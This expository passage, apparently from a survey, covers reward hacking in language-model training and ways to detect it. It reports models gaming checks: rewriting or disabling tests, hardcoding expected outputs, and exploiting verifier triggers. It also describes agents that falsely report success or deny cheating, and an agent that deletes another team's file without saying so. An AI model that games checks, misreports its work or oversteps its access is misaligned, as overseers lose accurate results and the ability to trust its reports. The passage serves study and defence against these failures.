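Reversing a whole group's results changes the sign of every advantage that GRPO calculates for that group. As with the randomly reversed rewards in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, this shrinks the average update without changing its direction, at least before GRPO caps large updates.

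Noise does more damage when it reverses the rewards of individual answers independently than when it reverses a whole group together. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right. Reversing the whole group leaves them tied, so GRPO still ignores them. If each answer has its own 10% chance of reversal, there is a 57% chance that at least one is marked wrong, and GRPO then trains on a difference that does not exist. The table gives the best score that Qwen3 8B reached with each source of reward.

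| Source of reward | Best score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.487 |
| Correct tests | 0.900 |
| 10% noise, all results for a group reversed together | 0.891 |
| 10% noise, one test reversed for a whole group | 0.893 |
| 10% noise, all tests for one answer reversed | 0.864 |
| 10% noise, each test result reversed separately | 0.854 |
| 30-billion-parameter model predicting the test results | 0.871 |
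| 4-billion-parameter model predicting the test results | 0.704 |

The two model verifiers differ in how often they are wrong and in what they get wrong. Each figure also comes from a single run, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered.

How much reward noise training can tolerate also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

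Plesner and colleagues point out that their artificial noise doesn't represent persistent blind spots. A real test suite that wrongly accepts a program will accept it every time.

### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

Suppose a policy answers a hard question correctly 2% of the time, and the verifier accepts all of its correct answers and 5% of its wrong ones. About 71% of the accepted answers are then wrong. If the false positives are random, training can still succeed, because any given correct answer always gets a reward of 1, while any given wrong answer gets 0.05 on average.

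Now suppose the same 5% of wrong answers always pass because they share a format that the verifier mishandles. They earn the same reward as right answers, so training with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of both by the same factor. Both grow until they replace all other answers, and the policy ends up wrong 71% of the time. The verifier's error rate and J are the same as in the previous case.

Egashira and colleagues (2026) tested this with arithmetic problems and deliberately faulty checkers. In Gupta and Joshi's account, training with a correct checker reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the trigger "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the policy produced the trigger at the start of training, multiplied by the extra reward it brought.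 A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this harm, presumably because solving the problem earned more reward.

Models can learn to exploit a checker even when nobody has planted a trigger. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff and colleagues used logic problems in which a model must find a rule that explains how a set of examples is labelled. The checker tested only whether the labels were correct. Gupta and Joshi report that trained models listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and that one model did this on up to 74% of the hard problems. In a training run, the proxy and true rewards began to diverge at about step 250 and differed by 3.5 points out of 10 at step 500.

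Gupta and Joshi conclude that the type of error matters more than its frequency, and that this explains most of the apparent disagreement between optimistic and pessimistic studies. Random errors mainly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. If the policy can trigger false positives, its true performance can level off or collapse, even if these errors are rare at first. Wilson and colleagues drew the same distinction between unrelated and shared errors in majority votes.

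The survey also finds that most remedies have been tested against only one kind of error. Almost all of the error rates it collects were measured on fixed sets of answers, so they may understate how often a policy will find a flaw once it is training against the verifier.

### A leaky suite that did little harm

The gaps in test suites that developers use fall between random noise and planted triggers. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured their effect in a preregistered experiment. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP exercises in two groups of five runs, with 400 steps per run. One group used the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise instead. Everything else was the same.

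The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the two groups differed by only 0.2 points on held-out exercises. The upper confidence limit on that difference was 0.75 points, below the maximum acceptable loss of 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance. Results were similar for two other small models.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that 48% were wrong. But the share of such programs was as high in the first steps of training as later, and untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. The policy seems to have been rewarded for mistakes it was already making, without learning to make them more often.

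A likely reason is that the gaps had little in common. A wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise is useless on the next, whereas the word "python" would work everywhere. The models were also small and trained only briefly. A larger model might learn to hardcode the answers to the only three tests it has to pass, a strategy that carries over to other exercises.

The gaps were also predictable. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the base model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The ranking of exercises by this count had a correlation of 0.80 with the false reward each later gave.

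### When the policy can edit the tests

Unlike the policy in Zhang's experiment, which could only submit programs, a coding agent can often edit the test files too. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a small environment. The model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and it receives two files, one for its solution and one with the test. It can earn the proxy reward by solving the problem, by changing the numbers or the target, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The true reward, which the researchers recorded but never used in training, checks the model's expression against the original problem.

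Eight open models trained directly with reinforcement learning. Two of them learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the arithmetic.

The team then added a common preparatory step, fine-tuning models on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, because o4-mini had occasionally rewritten the test when it couldn't find an answer. The six models that had not cheated before went through this fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, cheated on 80–90% of problems at their peak, and Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3% in the final evaluation. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all.

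The examples also influenced how models cheated. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had discovered cheating by itself changed the target to a number it could reach and never touched the test file.

In a further experiment, the team fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. Three smaller models learned to cheat, and they started earlier when the share of cheats was higher. Llama 3.2 3B eventually cheated on about 80% of problems at all three shares.

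Filtering by test results could not have removed the cheats, because they all passed. A self-improving loop that keeps the model's own solutions when they pass a test, as STaR and ReST-EM do, would also keep such cheats. If the model can alter the test, a few cheats in one round become training examples for the next.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Shao and colleagues (2025) showed that a rising benchmark score can be misleading evidence that a reward works. They trained Qwen models on mathematics with deliberately spurious rewards, including random ones. According to Zhang's summary, the random rewards produced large gains on MATH-500 because of a bias in how GRPO limits its updates.

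A random reward is as likely to be high for a wrong answer as for a right one, so its effects should average out to zero if there is no limit on how much an update can change a token's probability. The limit usually stops an update once the probability has changed by about 20% of its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.90, downward pushes stop at 0.72, but upward pushes continue freely because the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Over many random pushes, tokens that were already probable tend to become more probable. The policy becomes more committed to its usual answers, much as it does under majority voting, and accuracy rises if those answers are often right.

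Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen models could learn from incorrect labels, though Zhu and Kang (2026) disputed how much the models could learn this way. Gupta and Joshi built a set of wrong labels from a model's own mistakes and found that 16.4% of them were correct, so supposedly useless labels can contain information. In their experiments, removing that information by training entirely on the model's wrong answers lowered the MATH-500 score by 9 points compared with correct labels.

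Both findings are reasons to run a control with a random reward. If a new proxy raises a score by 15 points and random rewards raise it by 12, only about three points can be attributed to the proxy. Gupta and Joshi also cite a case in which changing only how a program extracts the final answer shifted mathematics scores by up to 10 points.

### Agents that rewrite code against a score

An agent can over-optimise a score without any change to its weights. It writes a program, then repeatedly tests and revises it, while a search procedure keeps the highest-scoring versions. This is a form of best-of-n selection in which later samples build on earlier ones.

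*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks. The reference solutions ranged from about 1,500 lines, for a program that reads a common data format, to about 110,000 lines, for an operating-system kernel. The agents received a written specification and visible tests that each covered a single feature. Hidden tests covered the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test checks all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations to work, so a correct program should pass both sets of tests.

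Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. The pass rate of Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on the search method. The gap grew with the size of the task. At the 90th percentile, it rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the tests' expected outputs in a table.

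Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference a reward hacking gap, which seems too broad. The lookup table is clearly a hack, but an agent that tries to build a database and fails to make its parts work together produces the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from lack of ability. The two failures still look alike to a developer who sees only the visible tests.

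Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. The largest gaps persisted throughout the search and often grew, as agents patched individual features to pass the visible tests without fixing the underlying design. No search method consistently gave the smallest gap. With OpenAI's Codex, keeping the best-scoring version so far gave the largest gap, but with another agent, OpenCode, it gave a smaller gap than tree search.

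### Generalising or maximising the metric

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, saw a clearer case of gaming on a real product. Their application listens to people reciting the Quran, and the task was to split an error-filled transcript into verses and identify each one. Claude Code and Codex each made three attempts, starting from an empty program and keeping every change that improved the error score on 258 recordings.

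Both agents found the same general algorithm. Claude Code then stopped early, with an average error of 0.078. Codex reached 0.007, largely by writing the answers to particular recordings into its program. Its three programs contained 19, 39 and 41 verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. Two of the Codex programs scored better than the reference answers, which had an error of 0.008 because two recordings were labelled inconsistently.

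For a second study, the team set aside a hidden test set, told both agents about it, removed the correct answers from the error reports and isolated each run from the others. The memorised answers disappeared. On the hidden recordings, Codex had an average error of 0.085 in identifying and splitting verses, against 0.121 for Claude Code, though Codex failed to reject a recording that was not a recitation. So Codex, which had gamed the first score, also wrote the general method that transferred better. Because the team made all four changes at once, it is unclear which stopped the memorisation. Three runs per agent are also too few to say much about the two products in general.

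### A self-improving agent that hacked less

An agent's own program is also code, so another agent can rewrite it. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with a system called AIDE² in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. An inner agent improves code for research tasks, such as training a small model, and sees a public score as it works. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's program, including its search strategy and memory, but not the language model it uses. The outer loop accepts a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions do better on private data that the inner agent never sees.

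In an eight-day run, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent the company's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks.

The team then measured reward hacking on writing fast GPU code, a kind of task not used in the selection. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for later ones, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent.

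This doesn't contradict SpecBench, because the two systems selected on different scores. SpecBench's searches were guided by the visible tests, so a program that exploited them could survive. AIDE² judged each agent by results the agent couldn't see, so exploiting the public score only wasted its budget. This plausibly explains the fall in hacking, but the team did not run the loop with selection on public scores to check. The decline comes from one lineage of agents, and about a third of the final agents' results still involved hacking.

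Private data can also become less reliable when it is used repeatedly to select models. The outer loop chose among 100 versions by their grades on private data, so some of the winner's lead probably came from luck. The four outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence.

### Reporting the best run

The same kind of luck affects published results. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, notes that repeated runs of a system on one task produce a distribution of outcomes because the agents and their starting conditions involve chance. Results also vary when a model is trained with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices.

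Suppose a method's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. If its developers run five seeds and report the best, they will overstate the average by about 2.3 points, or 3.1 with ten seeds. If they compare that best score with a single run of an equally good older method, the new method will appear better. Reporting the best seed also favours methods whose results vary more. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of five overstates the average by 4.7 points.

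Small tests make this worse. If a model has an even chance of solving each problem on a 30-problem mathematics test, its score has a standard deviation of 9 points from luck alone, and the best of five attempts at the test will be almost 11 points too high on average.

Choosing the best point in a run has a similar effect. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment with correct tests, Llama 3.1 8B reached a best score of 0.658 but finished at 0.505. Some of that fall may be real deterioration, which reporting only the best score would have hidden. Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.900 and finished at 0.884.

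To avoid the inflation, developers can report the average over all seeds, or choose a run using one set of problems and report its score on another. If a self-improving loop keeps the best of several runs in every round, each round needs separate problems for choosing and reporting. Otherwise the reported scores may rise steadily while the true quality stays the same.

### How often current models cheat

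*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The results match those in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this.

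OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. This table combines Gray Swan's published figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the test.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
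| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These figures mainly show a difference between developers and are weaker evidence of a change over time. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five earlier models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives cheating rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The newer OpenAI models' rates of about 1% are much lower, but the tasks and the definition of cheating were different.

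Reward-hacking rates vary so much between tests that a single figure means little. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offer shortcuts and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026, from the research organisation Transluce) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests had been converted.

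A low rate on such a test also doesn't show that the training rewards were accurate. A developer can train a model to stop cheating in recognisable ways while the test suites used in training still accept wrong programs that look like honest attempts, as the MBPP suite did in the leaky-suite experiment.

### Effects outside the task

Learning to exploit one reward can change how a model behaves on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on the arithmetic task also cheated on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, for instance by copying expected answers from the visible tests into their code.

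In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to hack its rewards, in the kind of coding environments Anthropic uses to train its products, also became misaligned in other ways. This is known as *emergent misalignment*, because nobody trained the model to behave badly outside the coding tasks. Zhang suggests that the effect depends on whether the behaviour is recognisably cheating, as rewriting a test is and submitting a wrong program that happens to pass is not. If that is right, natural gaps in a test suite should be less likely to cause this misalignment than a test file that the model can edit, but Zhang's experiment did not test this.

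A later forum post, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, similarly reports that models fine-tuned on fairly harmless hacks also chose hacks that required serious harm and evading oversight. It notes that the models' awareness of being tested may have influenced the result. InternetUA also describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

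One possible explanation is *reward-seeking*. A model might learn to work out what the grader will accept and aim for that, rather than learn a separate trick for each faulty test. This habit would carry over to tasks the model has never seen, and it would be hard to notice when the grader accepts only what the developer wants. Cheating on a new task is consistent with reward-seeking but doesn't prove it, since the model could be repeating a familiar kind of shortcut.

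Experiments with groups of agents help to separate these explanations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

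Nearly all the agents copied cheats labelled as accepted, but most also copied cheats labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The prospect of reward therefore mattered, but much of the spread of cheating looks like imitation, since an agent that cared only about acceptance should ignore cheats that had been rejected.

The cheating also carried over to a different problem with no earlier submissions to copy. There, 70% of agents that had once seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In research systems whose agents build on a shared record of earlier attempts, catching a cheat after other agents have read it may therefore not stop the cheating from spreading.

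## Detecting that the score and true quality have come apart

To repair a faulty score or stop training in time, developers need to know that something is wrong, and they can't tell this from the score alone. They can look for faults before training, when problems are easiest to fix, and for signs of trouble while the policy trains.

### Searching a verifier for wrong answers it accepts

Programmers often *fuzz* software, feeding it many deliberately awkward inputs to see where it fails. Ray (2026) fuzzes verifiers in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*. A generator starts from tasks with known answers and produces responses with particular faults, such as mentioning the right number but concluding with a different one. A stricter and a looser version of the verifier then grade each response. If the looser version accepts a response that the stricter one rejects, the developer has probably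 found a flaw.

Ray wrote verifiers for three kinds of task and included common programming mistakes in them. These verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong answers in arithmetic, 87% of the wrong calls to software tools and 56% of the wrong programs, while strict versions accepted none. Ray then added the strict checks one at a time. In arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 83% to 23%, and also requiring a closer numerical match reduced it to zero.

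Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All 10 mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer, which is a fault only if the developer wants to require that marking. A checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but failed to parse 24% of all responses, compared with 10% for math-verify. A validator for tool calls also accepted no wrong responses, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A low false-positive rate is therefore informative only alongside the share of responses the checker can parse.

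Fuzzing takes little compute, and Ray's experiments ran without a GPU. But it finds only the kinds of mistake that the generator can produce. The strict verifier is also a proxy, so the comparison won't reveal an error that both versions share. Ray showed that simple search procedures exploit the flawed verifiers, but did not train a language model against them.

### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

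A judge may have many weaknesses that a given policy never discovers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which one a policy will exploit first. For each known pattern of bad answer, they calculate

exposure = N · p · f,

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and f is the share of such responses that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is the number of rewards per step that the pattern should earn at the start of training. Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. A pattern that makes up 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. One that fools the judge 90% of the time but makes up only 0.5% of responses has an exposure of 1.2, so the policy should exploit the first pattern sooner.

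Lyu and colleagues tested this on maths problems, using 14 known patterns of worthless answer that some judges accept. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO against seven judges, in 36 main runs. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of these runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. In only six of the 12 was this also the pattern the judge accepted most often, and in only two was it the one the starting policy produced most often. For ten further runs, the team recorded predictions before training. They correctly named the first exploited pattern in nine, and in all nine exploitation began within the predicted range of steps.

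In the main runs, a pattern took hold after it had been rewarded roughly 230 to 800 times, so doubling its exposure roughly halved the time this took. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the worthless answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward and so received a large advantage.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. Liu and colleagues had also found in their reasoning-judge experiment that agreement on ordinary answers did not predict exploitation.

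The small policy produced these patterns naturally in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, so the team inserted them into the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning. The method also predicts only the first exploit, and it can't rank a weakness that nobody has listed. In three of four runs in one test, a different pattern had replaced the first exploit by the end of training.

### Simulating onset from smaller runs

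Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, predict when hacking will become common, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the policy's answers are hacks. Their simulator does not model the policy's weights. For each training prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other answer. At each step it draws a batch of answers from these probabilities and updates them by a rule of roughly this form:

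new probabilities ∝ a · (current probabilities) + b.

The values of a and b depend on which answers in the batch earned rewards. They also account for effects between prompts, since rewarding a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. The team estimated the rule from ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, then used it to forecast runs of a 4-billion-parameter model.

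The main test covered eight training plans that differed in settings such as prompt order, number of answers per prompt and learning rate. The model solved programming problems in an environment with a known loophole. SimHack's forecast of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and its ranking of the plans correlated at 0.85 with the real ranking. Using five real runs of each plan to predict five others gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. Onset varies a lot between runs, so the simulator probably did better because it could average over 100 simulated runs of each plan.

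Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose prompt orders. In real training, hacking became common 96.6% later on average under the four orders they selected than under four standard ones. An easy-to-hard order led to earlier hacking than many alternatives did, possibly because the hard problems concentrated at the end produce few correct answers to compete with the hacks.

Deng and colleagues also found that a policy that hacks more often at the start doesn't always reach onset sooner. They compared policies and training plans, where prompt order and learning rate can outweigh a difference in the initial hacking rate. Their finding is compatible with the results of Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns competing within the same run.

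SimHack needs a reliable detector to label the hacks in the reference runs, so it can't forecast a hack that no one has noticed. The reference runs must also use the same environment and pool of prompts as the run being forecast, so every new environment requires new reference runs.

### A second evaluator during training

The most direct check during training is to grade each saved version of the policy with a second evaluator that isn't used in the reward, and to plot both scores against training steps. If the proxy score keeps rising after the second score has levelled off or fallen, the policy is probably exploiting the proxy. This check adapts Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment for monitoring.

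It works only to the extent that the two evaluators make different errors. In the example where quality and error have equal variances, half of any high proxy score x is error. If the second evaluator's error has the same variance and a correlation of ρ with the first, that evaluator gives the answer an expected score of (1 + ρ)x/2, which leaves a visible gap of only

(1 − ρ) · x/2.

The best of 100 answers has a proxy score of about 3.5 and a true quality of 1.8. A second evaluator whose errors were unrelated to the proxy's would score it close to 1.8 and reveal the whole gap. If the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second evaluator would score it at 2.7 and reveal half the gap. If the errors were identical, the two scores would match and the developer would see no problem.

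For this reason, Mahmoud and colleagues drew their reference panel from three companies' models, but models from different companies can still make the same errors. For example, the deceptive strategy in Liu and colleagues' experiment worked on judges from the Qwen family and on two OpenAI models.

The second evaluator's scores must also be excluded from the reward. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor used to penalise hacks may stop detecting them later in training.

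### Testing detectors on planted biases

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need to know when hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a testbed for this purpose called CHERRL. One judge grades each answer against a rubric, and a second checks for a single planted feature, which earns a bonus of 0.5. The training reward is the grade plus the bonus, but the researchers record the two separately, so they can see how much of a rising reward comes from the bonus.

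Researchers planted four biases in the reward, one at a time, favouring particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on instruction-following tasks and, separately, on health questions. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the rewarded feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover in time.

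The team measures the average difference between the training reward and the clean reward, and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the planted feature. Onset is the first step at which both measures, after smoothing, exceed set thresholds. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, the team tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478 across the six runs.

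On each set of tasks, hacking began earlier when the planted feature was more strongly associated with good answers at the start of training. In every run but one, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after hacking began, so a slow detector would have missed most of the increase.

In the same testbed, using Arena-Hard as a second evaluator would not have revealed the problem. Training on instructions with the self-praise bias lowered the policy's score on a strict instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7, while training without the bias raised it to 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the policy trained with the bias scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3. The team suspects that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences that the policy had learned to exploit.

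The detectors received the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from the training logs, but not the reward's separate parts. The team's detector is a language-model agent that compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut that could explain the difference, and narrows down the step at which the shortcut appeared. The team compared it with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and with simpler monitors that examined the policy's written reasoning one step at a time.

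| Detector | Runs in which it found hacking | Average distance from the reference onset |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built agent, with two different models | 6 of 6 | 20 and 28 steps |
| Claude Code, with four different models | 6 of 6 | 33 to 70 steps |
| Step-by-step monitors, without and with the score | 3 of 6 | 72 and 100 steps |

The averages for the monitors cover only the runs in which they found hacking. A habit such as self-praise can look harmless in a single answer and suspicious only in comparison with earlier answers, which may explain why the monitors missed half the cases.

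All six runs in this comparison contained a hack, so the comparison shows how accurately the detectors identify when hacking began, but not how often they would raise a false alarm. The agent could also compare late answers with early ones, so it might do less well during a live run, when the log contains only the first signs of a change.

### Asking whether the policy has absorbed the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues' *self-internalisation gap* requires no second evaluator. It compares how probable an answer is when the policy sees only the prompt with how probable it is when the policy also sees the rubric. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in view. The gap is then

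Δ = average of [ ℓ(y | x) − ℓ(y | x, rubric) ],

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of an answer y to a prompt x. The average covers ten answers to each of 300 test prompts. If such answers average −0.5 nats per token with the rubric and −0.8 without it, Δ is −0.3. As the policy learns to write in the same way without seeing the rubric, Δ rises towards zero.

Mahmoud's team calculated the gap throughout their four main rubric runs, which used a weak or a strong judge on medical or science questions. Within each run, the gap correlated with the reference panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. The two peaked within 100 training steps of each other in every run, including the weak-judge runs, where the judge's own score was still at or near its highest when training ended. The pattern also held for two larger policies trained with the weak judge on medical questions.

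The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two measures that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly. The runs with the weak judge are better evidence, since both the gap and the panel's score stopped improving partway through. A margin of 100 steps is also fairly wide for medical runs that the team tested up to step 450. The team trained each configuration only once.

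The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, Δ kept improving to the end, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it graded without the rubrics. Δ indicates whether the policy is still getting closer to what it would write with the rubric in view, so if the rubric rewards padding, an improving Δ may mean that the answers are becoming more padded.

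### Questions that reveal a coming hack

A policy may learn how to exploit its reward before it does so often. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) call this PRIME, after the title of their paper, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, and test for it with questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems, using an incomplete test suite with three known ways to pass without solving the problem. A complete suite supplied the gold reward.

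At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy a fixed set of programs that passed the incomplete test suite but failed the complete one. They asked it whether each program solved the problem, whether the tests would accept the program, and what would allow it to pass. Two language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which the policy earned at least 4 on all three questions.

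The three abilities appeared in that order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a rate of at least 25% at two successive checkpoints, began at about step 164. The combined score passed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier. Beigi and colleagues call this threshold descriptive, because they observed the 40-step lead in their own runs and did not test whether it predicts hacking in new ones.

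Stronger evidence comes from checkpoints where the policy was hacking less than 5% of the time. The hacking rate 20 steps later was 5% if the PRIME score was low and 37% if it was high. By comparison, the later rate was 25% at checkpoints where the score was low but the policy was already hacking 15–30% of the time. About a third of the understanding of exploits that the policy showed when asked directly was also missing from the reasoning it wrote while solving problems.

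The team looked for the same abilities in the network's internal activations. For each question, they averaged the activations for high-scoring replies and for low-scoring replies, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction to track. Signals along these directions appeared a few steps before the matching replies did. However, the team calculated the directions from a checkpoint at step 200, after sustained hacking had begun. A developer who wanted an early warning would need directions from a previous run, and these might not apply to the new one.

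A high PRIME score doesn't mean that a policy is hacking. After a policy that had learned to hack was switched to the gold reward, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed above 0.7. When the flawed reward was restored, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps. The score therefore measures an ability to hack that the policy may not be using, so a developer with a sound reward could see many false alarms. All of these results come from programming tasks with exploits that were known in advance.

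### Unusual answers inside a reward model

Hacked answers may be outliers in a reward model's internal representation, or *latent space*, even when the model gives them high scores. *InfoRM* (2024) trains a reward model with an *information bottleneck*, which makes this representation keep what helps to predict preferences and discard other details. The paper's *cluster separation index* groups the trained policy's answers into clusters in the latent space and measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the supervised model, the version before reinforcement learning. It combines these distances into one number. In the paper's RLHF runs, a sudden jump in the index coincided with over-optimisation.

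*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a follow-up, measures how unusual each answer is without forming clusters. It uses the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ),

where h is the answer's position, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the supervised model's answers. This measures distance relative to normal variation. If ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 4 in another, unrelated direction, a shift of four units counts as 4 in the first and only 1 in the second. Hacked answers in the paper's RLHF experiments stood out as outliers, while normal answers from the trained policy stayed close to the supervised model's.

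Neither measure needs a list of exploits, but *InfoRM* reports that its index doesn't work with ordinary reward models, in which outliers and over-optimised answers are only weakly related. Both measures detect novelty rather than low quality. A policy that learned to write much better answers might also move away from the supervised model, and a hack that resembles an ordinary answer, such as a confident false statement, might go undetected.

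### Measuring why a trait spreads

A developer who notices that a policy has become more flattering or more evasive may still not know what in training caused the change. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 3 December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team, which includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the method across several reinforcement-learning pipelines. Arguments about why traits become more or less common are mostly qualitative, and the team wants researchers to use measurements to compare and test them, so that developers can treat the causes of misaligned traits.

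*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to address a similar problem. The equation has the same form as Shapira and colleagues' formula for agreement with users, but applies to any trait and to the weight that training gives each answer. Suppose 20% of answers sound confident, and training gives them an average weight of 1.2, compared with 1.0 for the rest. The share of confident answers then rises to 0.2 × 1.2 / 1.04, or 23%, where 1.04 is the average weight of all answers. A trait can spread this way even if the reward ignores it, for example when confident answers earn more only because they are more often right.

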